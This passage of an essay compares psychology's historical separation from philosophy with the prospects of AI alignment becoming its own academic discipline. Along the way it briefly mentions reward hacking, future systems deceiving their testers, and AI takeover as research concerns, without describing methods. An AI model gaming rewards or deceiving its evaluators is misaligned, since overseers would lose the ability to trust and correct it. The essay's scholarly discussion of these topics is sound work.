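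But strict control could remove the thing being studied. Experimenters used material that meant nothing to their subjects, so that earlier associations would not affect the results. In 1920, for example, Clark Hull used Chinese characters to study how people form concepts. When W. C. Holz and N. H. Azrin surveyed research on conditioning speech in 1966, they rejected every study in which the context might have influenced the speaker. They were left with nonsense syllables, the utterances of mentally ill people, and ways to improve the pronunciation of sounds such as "s". Eleanor Rosch later pointed out that people given no context imagine a normal one, so the experimenters may not have removed the influence they were worried about.

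Defenders of the experimenters can reasonably reply that every science sets some questions aside, and that narrow experiments gave psychologists results that people with different theories could check. The controls and statistics were still useful when psychologists returned, fairly soon, to broader questions about memory and thought. Pannu and co-authors traced which works were cited together in 332,498 psychology articles and found a major shift between about 1955 and 1975, as cognitive psychology took shape. Leahey's *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* describes both the rise of behaviourism and the later cognitive turn as rapid but continuous change. On that reading, the cognitive psychologists built on existing work.

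The official creed was also stricter than what psychologists did. Toulmin and Leary concede that much theorising between the 1930s and the 1950s did not follow the official rules. They say that most American psychologists neglected sensation and perception for several decades, but Fernberger found a steady supply of papers on these subjects throughout the Association's history, with a slight increase after 1927. The number of papers grew more slowly than the membership.

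The reply is convincing against the claim that narrowing did permanent damage. It is weaker as a defence of the years before 1955, when a student interested in language or culture would have found little encouragement. Some of the preference for measurement has also lasted. *Publication Trends for Qualitative Inquiry* (Stecyk, Wendt and Blackmore, 2025) refers to the "long-standing dominance of quantitative methods".

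It is also doubtful that leaving philosophy caused the narrowing. Some philosophers encouraged it. Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry called for objective accounts of consciousness and purpose and influenced the behaviourist Edward Tolman, and Edgar Singer influenced Edwin Guthrie's choice of career. Mills notes that behaviourists contradicted themselves by excluding philosophy while relying on positivism and pragmatism, both philosophical doctrines. Drawing on the historian Laurence Smith, he adds that Hull, Tolman and Skinner each developed a version of positivism independently of the Viennese positivists. These psychologists rejected some kinds of philosophy and kept others, and they could have done the same in a joint department.

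### Philosophy without psychology

Philosophers also gained from the split. They had their own association and meetings, and they could train and hire by their own standards without judging laboratory work. Like other American scholars of the time, they increasingly wrote for specialists with doctorates. Toulmin and Leary stress that philosophers often led the call for an independent psychology, for economic as well as intellectual reasons. The economic reason was clearer in Germany, where each chair given to an experimenter left one fewer for a philosopher. In 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition against such appointments, and Wundt wrote against the proposed separation.

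The intellectual reason was a fear of psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are really laws about how people think. The German mathematician Gottlob Frege attacked it in the 1880s, and Edmund Husserl did so at length in 1900. Their basic objection was that psychologists describe how people actually reason, and people can reason differently and often make mistakes. A valid argument would remain valid even if everyone rejected it. So no experiment on reasoning could establish a law of logic, and philosophers did not need a laboratory to study logic.

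Philosophers then began to study the mind and the world through the sentences people use about them. Bertrand Russell's 1905 analysis of "The present King of France is bald" became a model. The sentence seems to describe someone who doesn't exist. Russell restated it as the claim that there is exactly one king of France and that he is bald, which is false. His analysis requires no facts about the speaker, whereas an earlier British philosopher might have asked what idea the speaker had in mind. In 1932 Carnap applied a similar approach to psychology. He argued that a sentence about someone's excitement has the same content as a sentence about the state of that person's body, including how it is disposed to react.

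Losing psychology probably contributed to this change in America, but it was not the main cause. Frege was writing before the American associations existed. Russell worked in Britain, where, as Hatfield notes, psychology became institutionally independent more slowly than in the United States. In America, the change came long after the separation. Most American philosophers remained idealists, pragmatists or realists for decades after 1901, and logic and the analysis of language became dominant only around the middle of the century, after Carnap and other European philosophers had emigrated to the United States.

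The best evidence on the other side is Feinerer and Green's finding that psychological material almost vanished from two leading philosophy journals after 1903. Philosophers then had to redefine their subject. The split did not determine how they did so, but it left them with fewer colleagues who had a professional reason to object when a new kind of philosophy made no use of experiments. Worries about psychologism had also helped cause the split, since they were one reason philosophers wanted psychologists to leave.

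### Harvard's psychologists divide again

Harvard's psychologists remained divided after they got their own department. Boring called the two sides biotropes and sociotropes. The biotropes, including Boring, studied sensation, perception and the physiology behind them. The sociotropes, including Allport and Henry Murray, studied personality, social behaviour and mental illness, and had more in common with social scientists.

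In 1941, according to The Harvard Crimson, Murray joined the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, the sociologist Talcott Parsons and others in proposing a new department. Harvard's president, James Bryant Conant, was busy with war work and did not approve it. The war strengthened the case for the proposal, because scholars from several fields worked together on problems such as morale. Capshew writes that Murray and Allport thought the existing arrangements favoured experimental psychology. Psychologists had made much the same complaint about philosophers twelve years earlier. According to Capshew, Boring had some sympathy for Murray and Allport but would not fundamentally change the department's program.

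The Faculty of Arts and Sciences approved the Department of Social Relations in 1946, though Capshew dates it to 1945. Chaired by Parsons, it combined sociologists, social anthropologists and the psychologists who studied personality and social behaviour. Boring's side kept a smaller Department of Psychology. The philosophers' departure may have made this second split more likely, since they had backed both Allport and Murray in earlier disputes over appointments. But the two sides wanted different colleagues and different training for their students, and philosophers probably could not have settled that disagreement.

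The new department attracted excellent students and staff, but it also broke into groups. Edward Pattullo, who directed Harvard's Center for Behavioral Sciences, told the Crimson that it came to work like four departments under one name. Others said that by the 1950s it was giving tenure for work in a particular field and paying little attention to the common subject. In 1972 Harvard merged what was left of it with the psychology department.

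Psychologists also divided nationally. Applied psychologists had their own association from 1937 to 1945, and tension continued after the two groups reunited. Marshall's *Scientists Divorce Practitioners* describes researchers who had complained for two decades that practitioners dominated the American Psychological Association and filled its time with matters such as health insurance. In 1988 many of these researchers founded a separate society.

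### Work across the boundary

Some philosophers and psychologists never stopped meeting. The Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology, founded in 1904, still holds joint meetings. A shared name is a less reliable sign of contact. According to Hatfield, the British journal *Mind* kept "Psychology and Philosophy" in its subtitle until 1974, long after it had stopped publishing psychological work.

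The two fields came closer again through cognitive science, which developed from the 1950s as the joint study of the mind by psychologists, philosophers, linguists, computer scientists and others. Philosophers and psychologists founded another joint body, the Society for Philosophy and Psychology, in 1974.

Research on how people understand other minds shows what psychologists and philosophers could each contribute. In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether a chimpanzee understands what someone else wants or believes. They showed a chimpanzee films of a person with a problem, such as food out of reach, and she usually chose the photograph that showed the solution. Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that she could have done this without thinking about the person's beliefs. They suggested a test in which someone believes something false, because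 an observer who considered only the facts would then wrongly predict what that person would do.

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner ran such a test with children in 1983. In their story, a boy puts chocolate in one cupboard and his mother moves it to another while he is out. Three-year-olds usually say he will look where the chocolate is now, while older children increasingly say he will look where he left it. The philosophers had found a flaw in the original experiment and described a better one, which psychologists could run without sharing a department with them.

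## Whether the case is a precedent for AI alignment

Psychologists took their questions from philosophy and many of their methods from physiology, and they ended up with departments of their own. AI alignment has similarly mixed origins, so one might expect it to follow the same path. An argument from precedent would go like this:

1. Alignment is a hybrid field, meaning that its researchers bring one discipline's methods to another's questions, as psychologists did.
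2. Psychology became independent under certain conditions, such as a growing number of specialists and outside demand for their work.
3. Those conditions brought its independence about.
4. Alignment meets the same conditions, or soon will.
5. Alignment will therefore become independent too.

This conclusion is only a prediction, and anyone who thinks alignment should become independent also has to show that separation would do more good than harm. Universities might create alignment departments that leave the field worse off, or never create ones it badly needs. None of the authors discussed below uses psychology as the precedent, so this is a reconstruction of how the argument might go.

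### Alignment's parent fields

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces work on AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a very capable AI might escape human control. In 2016 a group of researchers turned these worries into five technical problems for machine learning, the study of computer systems that learn from data. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

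Alignment therefore fits the definition of a hybrid field fairly well. But psychologists got their questions from the philosophers they shared departments with, and their growing use of experiments gave them a reason to leave. Alignment researchers at universities mostly work among computer scientists, who supplied their methods. If fields belong with others that use the same method, as the separatists argued for psychology, then alignment belongs with machine learning. A closer historical parallel would be psychologists trying to leave a physiology department.

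Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, doubts that alignment is a new field and argues that it is a type of human-centered computing, an established field that includes the study of how people interact with computers. This is reasonable if alignment means building systems that respect what people intend and value. It is less convincing for research on whether a future system might deceive its testers, because the testers may know exactly what they want and still be unable to get it.

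A commenter on *Alignment versus AI alignment* disagrees, arguing that no existing discipline is well placed to study alignment because the disciplines that study human values are far from engineering and engineers rarely study values directly. The gap is real, but a new discipline is only one way to bridge it. James and Wundt, for example, both worked across physiology and philosophy while they held posts in philosophy.

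### Alignment on the six marks

The table compares alignment with psychology at three dates: 1892, when psychologists founded their association; 1904, when Illinois created its psychology department; and 1929, when Michigan created one. Blank cells mark points the available evidence does not settle.

| Mark of independence | Psychology, 1892 | Psychology, 1904 | Psychology, 1929 | AI alignment, late 2026 |
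|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated posts | A few chairs | More; about 200 psychologists in 1903 | Common | Yes, in companies and research institutes; number in universities unknown |
| Laboratories | About 15 | About 50 | Over 100 | Several research groups and centers; total unknown |
| Journals | 1 | At least 3 | About 17 | 1, just starting |
| Association with its own entry rule | Yes, loosely applied | Yes, loosely applied | Yes, strict | |
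| Doctorate | | Yes; fourth among the sciences in number | Yes | Partly; programs in AI safety more broadly |
| Department | Possibly Clark | Illinois, possibly Clark | Most large universities | None known |

Alignment researchers in universities are hard to count because many hold posts in other subjects. *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML*, from the department of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Irvine, lists safety, interpretability and controllability among many areas that would suit the post. An alignment researcher could get that job, but so could someone who designs computing hardware, and the department will decide which it needs more.

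Several universities have opened centers for AI alignment rather than laboratories like those psychologists opened. In October 2026 the University of California San Diego announced one with $1 million over three years and another $250,000 in shared computing. Fox's *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence* reports that a data scientist and a philosopher lead its alignment work together. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* describes a center that receives money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and tries to anticipate problems with future systems.

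New York State launched a much larger center the following month. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports $30 million from donors, an initial $25 million from the state university system, and access to a $500 million computing project. More than 80 scientists will take part but stay at their home institutions. They will study alignment along with other subjects, including hardware security and biosecurity, so these sums do not show how much money alignment receives.

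The closest thing to an alignment department is at the University at Buffalo. In *UB to launch Department of AI and Society this fall* (2025), the university announced a department that would use state funds for computing and new faculty, with a linguist as associate chair. By January 2026, it had admitted nearly 200 students for the fall to degrees that the department supports (University at Buffalo, 2026). These degrees combine AI with subjects such as communication and policy analysis, so the field is related to alignment but distinct from it. Still, a university can evidently create a department for a new subject quickly when the state provides $5 million for it.

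Doctoral training also covers more than alignment. University of York's *Safe AI training* describes the United Kingdom's first multidisciplinary doctoral program devoted entirely to AI safety, which draws on engineering, philosophy, law, the health sciences and other fields. King's College London's *STaR-AI* doctoral program relies on specialists from existing departments of informatics, digital humanities and law.

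Some funding for students is insecure. The Future of Life Institute's *Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, which began in 2021, will not take applications in the fall of 2026 while the institute reconsiders its direction. Psychology at Johns Hopkins was similarly insecure while it depended on Hall.

The table lists no association for alignment because the best candidate, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also covers safety and ethics. It may help people in these fields meet, but there is no clear sign that it decides who counts as an alignment researcher, the way the American Psychological Association eventually decided who counted as a psychologist.

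On these marks, alignment is closest to psychology in 1892, with one new journal, some research groups and hardly any departmental control. It lacks an association like the one psychologists founded that year, but has far more money and computing than they had. A psychologist in 1892 could not have predicted from these marks that Illinois would create a department in 12 years or that Harvard would take 42.

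### A journal of its own

The strongest parallel with psychology is the new *Alignment Journal*. Its managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel, complain in *An alignment journal coming soon* that existing venues lack suitable reviewers for some kinds of alignment research. They also think that machine learning conferences tend to favour papers that improve scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, and a theoretical paper may not improve any score. Online forums are faster, but they rarely certify that a paper is sound.

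Career incentives are also part of the problem. *An alignment journal features and policies* points out that workshop papers do not count as formal publications and that universities seldom reward experts for reviewing work on forums. The journal's founders have an interest in finding gaps for it to fill, and they may be wrong about some of them. But a young researcher who needs a post in a computer science department still has good reason to write what computer science conferences accept.

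*The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* describes who runs the journal and how it works. Eight senior editors control its scholarly decisions, and seven advisers help them. In September 2026 the editors were inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. A pooled donor fund is paying for the first year.

The editors include several people who came to alignment from other disciplines. Daniel Murfet, for example, was a mathematician with the Australian equivalent of a tenured post before he became head of research at Timaeus, an alignment research organisation. His move resembles what Ben-David and Collins call role hybridization, except that he left the university, while the scholar in their theory moves to another discipline within it.

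Another difference from psychology's journal is that the *Alignment Journal*'s editors want more room for theory, whereas experimenters in the 1890s wanted more room for experiments and less for philosophy. The editors want each paper to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared, and they will normally reject a paper without review if it only presents a new benchmark.

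The journal's editors are cautious about philosophy, however. When a commenter on the announcement asked whether they would publish very speculative philosophy, the reply was that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new technical journal. In their later statement of scope, the editors welcome moral philosophy but say they are unlikely, for now, to review papers on human–AI interaction, cognitive science or the social effects of AI. They have therefore left out, at least at first, much of the field to which Gilbert thinks alignment belongs.

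### Separate communities within alignment

Psychologists disagreed about their subject, but by 1906 their association could decide who counted as a psychologist. It is less clear who would belong to an alignment discipline. Another commenter on the journal's announcement asked why the journal used the name "alignment", since its scope seemed closer to theoretical AI safety.

Roytburg and Miller studied the division between AI safety, which they associate with loss of control and deceptive systems, and AI ethics, which they associate with present harms such as bias. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, first with 216 keywords and then with a language model. They classified 45 per cent of the 6,442 as purely about safety, 46 per cent as purely about ethics, and the rest as mixed.

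They then linked authors who had written papers together. Among authors with at least two papers in the set, 83.1 per cent of links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five steps through shared co-authors, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were unrelated to the network's structure.

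But individuals are less sharply divided than one might think from the figure of 83.1 per cent. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had papers that matched keywords from both sides. Co-authorship also doesn't capture when people read and use each other's work without writing together.

Roytburg and Miller also report that about 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two communities, but their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 86.4 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few authors having very many collaborators, which would happen in almost any research network. The concentration is weak evidence of a special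 shortage of people who work across the boundary.

None of this shows that alignment is leaving machine learning. Nine of the twelve conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, so both communities were still publishing at their parent field's meetings. The sample omits journals and papers that were not peer reviewed, so it cannot show how much alignment research appears elsewhere.

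Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, find a different division. Some researchers study a model's inputs and outputs, while others study the internal activity that produces its answers. Reis and La Cava believe the two groups communicate too little and each misses failures the other could catch. They draw lessons from immunology and cybersecurity, where several independent defenses work against the same threat.

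### Three aims under one name

People who agree to call their work alignment may also want different things from it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three aims:

- Task reliability means that a system does what its developers or users want it to do.
- Social judiciousness means that a system in use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society.
- Takeover avoidance means that a very capable future system does not pursue undesirable goals in the world.

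A system can meet one aim and fail another. A recommender system might reliably get people to click on videos, as its developers intended, but also make some viewers addicted. Researchers may also disagree about whether a change is an improvement. Making a chatbot state fewer falsehoods should reduce misinformation, but someone worried about an AI takeover might object that a better-informed system could also become better at deceiving its testers.

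Jha and colleagues conclude that the three aims compete, but they concede that some work can serve more than one. For example, filtering training data may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance without much loss of the abilities that matter for task reliability. Their examples show that the aims can conflict, but not how often, and they leave it to later experiments to find out how often a reduction in falsehoods comes with a greater ability to deceive.

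They recommend that conferences create separate tracks and reviewer groups for different kinds of alignment research. They consider Roytburg and Miller's plans to unite safety and ethics premature, because researchers who rarely collaborate may have good reasons not to. However, they describe the earlier study as a citation analysis, when it measured co-authorship.

Disagreement about aims would not prevent alignment from becoming independent. For much of the time that psychologists were getting their own departments, they argued about whether their subject was consciousness or behaviour. But an alignment department might have trouble staying together, as Harvard's psychologists did after they left the philosophers.

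### Whether the same causes are at work

The third step, that certain conditions brought about psychology's independence, is the weakest. Illinois created a department before the army tests, Michigan did so only after the head of philosophy died, and Harvard had no separate department for decades despite its famous laboratory. No set of conditions reliably produced a department at a predictable time, so there is no clear threshold for alignment to reach.

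It is hard to predict from psychology's history when alignment might become independent. Psychology departments came between 12 and about 59 years after laboratories, with a median of 33. Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, and counting from then would put alignment departments anywhere from 2028 to 2075, with a middle estimate of 2049. The starting point is also debatable, because the psychology intervals are counted from the opening of a laboratory, while 2016 is the date of a phrase.

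Individual causes, such as outside demand, can still be compared. Outside demand for work on AI is strong, and New York's governor justified the state's new center by saying that the stakes are "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". But the state met this demand by connecting scientists in existing departments. Universities were likewise able to meet much of the demand for psychology without creating psychology departments.

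Student numbers may matter more in the long run, because large courses need many teachers. Buffalo's admissions suggest that students want degrees about AI and society, but there is no comparable figure for alignment. Outsiders can't predict local politics. A university president who cared about alignment could create a department next year, as Neilson did for psychology at Smith, or a powerful head of computer science could block one for decades.

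### Research inside AI companies

Psychologists in 1892 worked almost entirely in universities, asylums and schools. Many leading alignment researchers now work for the companies whose systems they study, and some also hold university posts. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who advises the *Alignment Journal*, is on OpenAI's safety team and is a professor at Toronto. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor of the journal, leads a team at Google DeepMind and teaches at Stanford.

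University departments are only one of the institutions that decide what these people can do. A company's alignment team may have a leader who chooses the staff and spends the budget, a kind of leader Michigan's psychologists lacked until 1929. But executives can close the team or reassign its members, and they may have commercial reasons to do so. The six marks, chosen to fit a university discipline, do not measure independence from an employer.

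Companies also control much of what alignment researchers would need to study. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) describes the choices companies make that shape how a system behaves: whose preferences to collect, what instructions to give the people who rate a model's answers, how to settle disagreements among raters, and which written principles the model should follow. The paper offers a method for examining these decisions but does not measure how companies make them. An outside researcher who cannot see these decisions will have trouble explaining why one model behaves better than another.

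### A much larger and faster parent field

Philosophy was a small field when psychologists began to leave, and the Psychological Association already had more members than the Philosophical Association had founders. By contrast, Roytburg and Miller classified less than 3 per cent of the papers they collected as purely about safety, and about 6 per cent as about either safety or ethics. Counting papers is not the same as counting researchers, and their filters may have missed some papers, but alignment is clearly a small part of its parent field.

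Alignment's small size could lead it to separate from machine learning or prevent it from doing so. A small group is more likely to have its papers judged by people who know little about the subject, as MacKinlay and Riedel complain. It is also less able to fill the committees and teach the courses that a department needs. Psychology's departure changed what philosophers studied, whereas most machine learning researchers might hardly notice if alignment left.

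Machine learning also changes much faster than philosophy did. Carnegie Mellon's center describes early safety researchers as either working on the narrow systems of their day or theorising about systems that did not yet exist. Now "alignment" often refers to something concrete, such as the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. MacKinlay and Riedel hope eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. If a university spent several years planning an alignment department, its plans could be for an earlier version of the field.

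### Access to the newest systems

A psychologist who left the philosophy department could take all the necessary equipment. Münsterberg had priced the materials for a practical course at about a dollar. An alignment researcher, by contrast, may need expensive computing power and access to a system that only one company has.

This access is often limited. Researchers need a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to examine its internal workings. Reis and La Cava note that many developers of the most advanced models keep the weights private, so outside researchers can study only the models' behaviour. Outsiders can then run some of the tests they most need, such as looking for internal signs of deception, only on less advanced or older models. Reis and La Cava want developers to release more weights openly.

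Separation could do serious harm by causing researchers to fall behind. Psychologists kept to an early version of logical positivism after philosophers had begun to revise it. Alignment researchers who kept testing old models might likewise miss a dangerous kind of behaviour that appears only in new ones.

The objection has limits. Staying in a computer science department would not solve the problem, because the department cannot give its members a company's private weights either. And a theorist who proves something about all learning systems of a certain kind may not need access to any particular one. So theoretical alignment, which the new journal's editors favour, could probably separate from machine learning more easily than experimental work could.

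### Fields that never separated

Even if psychology and alignment were very similar, psychology would be only one case, and people remember it as a discipline because it became one. Its history would look the same whether half of all hybrid fields eventually get their own departments or only one in twenty does, but alignment's prospects would be much better if half do.

To estimate a hybrid field's prospects, a historian would have to list hybrid fields as they stood before their outcomes were known, and follow them all. In psychology's own history, Harvard's Department of Social Relations combined several fields and had excellent staff and students, yet it lasted only 26 years. Cognitive science differs in that its researchers have been able to work together while belonging to separate disciplines.

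Human-centered computing may be another field without its own department. Gilbert calls it an existing academic field, and he works in both a school of information and a computer science division at Michigan. If alignment followed that example, it could have its own experts, meetings and journals without an alignment department.

### Whether alignment should separate

The argument for separation is partly about standards. With their own department, alignment researchers could hire someone whose work is important for safety but does not improve any benchmark, and could design a doctorate that included moral philosophy as well as machine learning. *The role of academia in AI safety* says the early field relied on independent research centers because its members thought universities were not ready for it. The paper argues that AI safety should now become a respected academic field, though it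 acknowledges that universities are slow and bureaucratic.

However, a field can gain respect without having its own department. Psychology was already producing many doctorates when most of its professors still shared departments with philosophers. An alignment researcher may also gain more respect from a computer science post than from one in a new department that computer scientists do not take seriously.

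The main argument against separation is that safety should be part of how people build AI. If a separate group of specialists is responsible for it, other researchers may feel free to ignore it, and the specialists will have to repair systems they did not help design. Computer security has sometimes had this problem. The psychology case offers little guidance on this argument, because the psychologists' departure from philosophy departments raised no safety concerns.

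Roytburg and Miller also want closer ties between safety and ethics, through shared benchmarks and conference tracks that require technical and social researchers to write papers together. This conflicts somewhat with Jha and colleagues' proposal for separate reviewers, but a conference could have different experts review research on AI takeover and research on bias, and also hold a joint session for people who want to combine them.

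Such arrangements are easier to reverse than an alignment department with permanent posts. MacKinlay and Riedel say they will publish their journal's performance and continue the journal only if researchers find it useful. Journals and review tracks also address the complaint with the most evidence, that the people who now judge alignment papers are often the wrong ones.

A department of their own would give alignment researchers control over hiring. That would be valuable if computer science departments regularly turned down strong alignment researchers because their work did not look enough like machine learning, much as Harvard's philosophers kept Boring from choosing his own colleagues. There is no good evidence yet about how often computer science departments do this. A record of such rejections would be a better reason to create alignment departments than the precedent of psychology.
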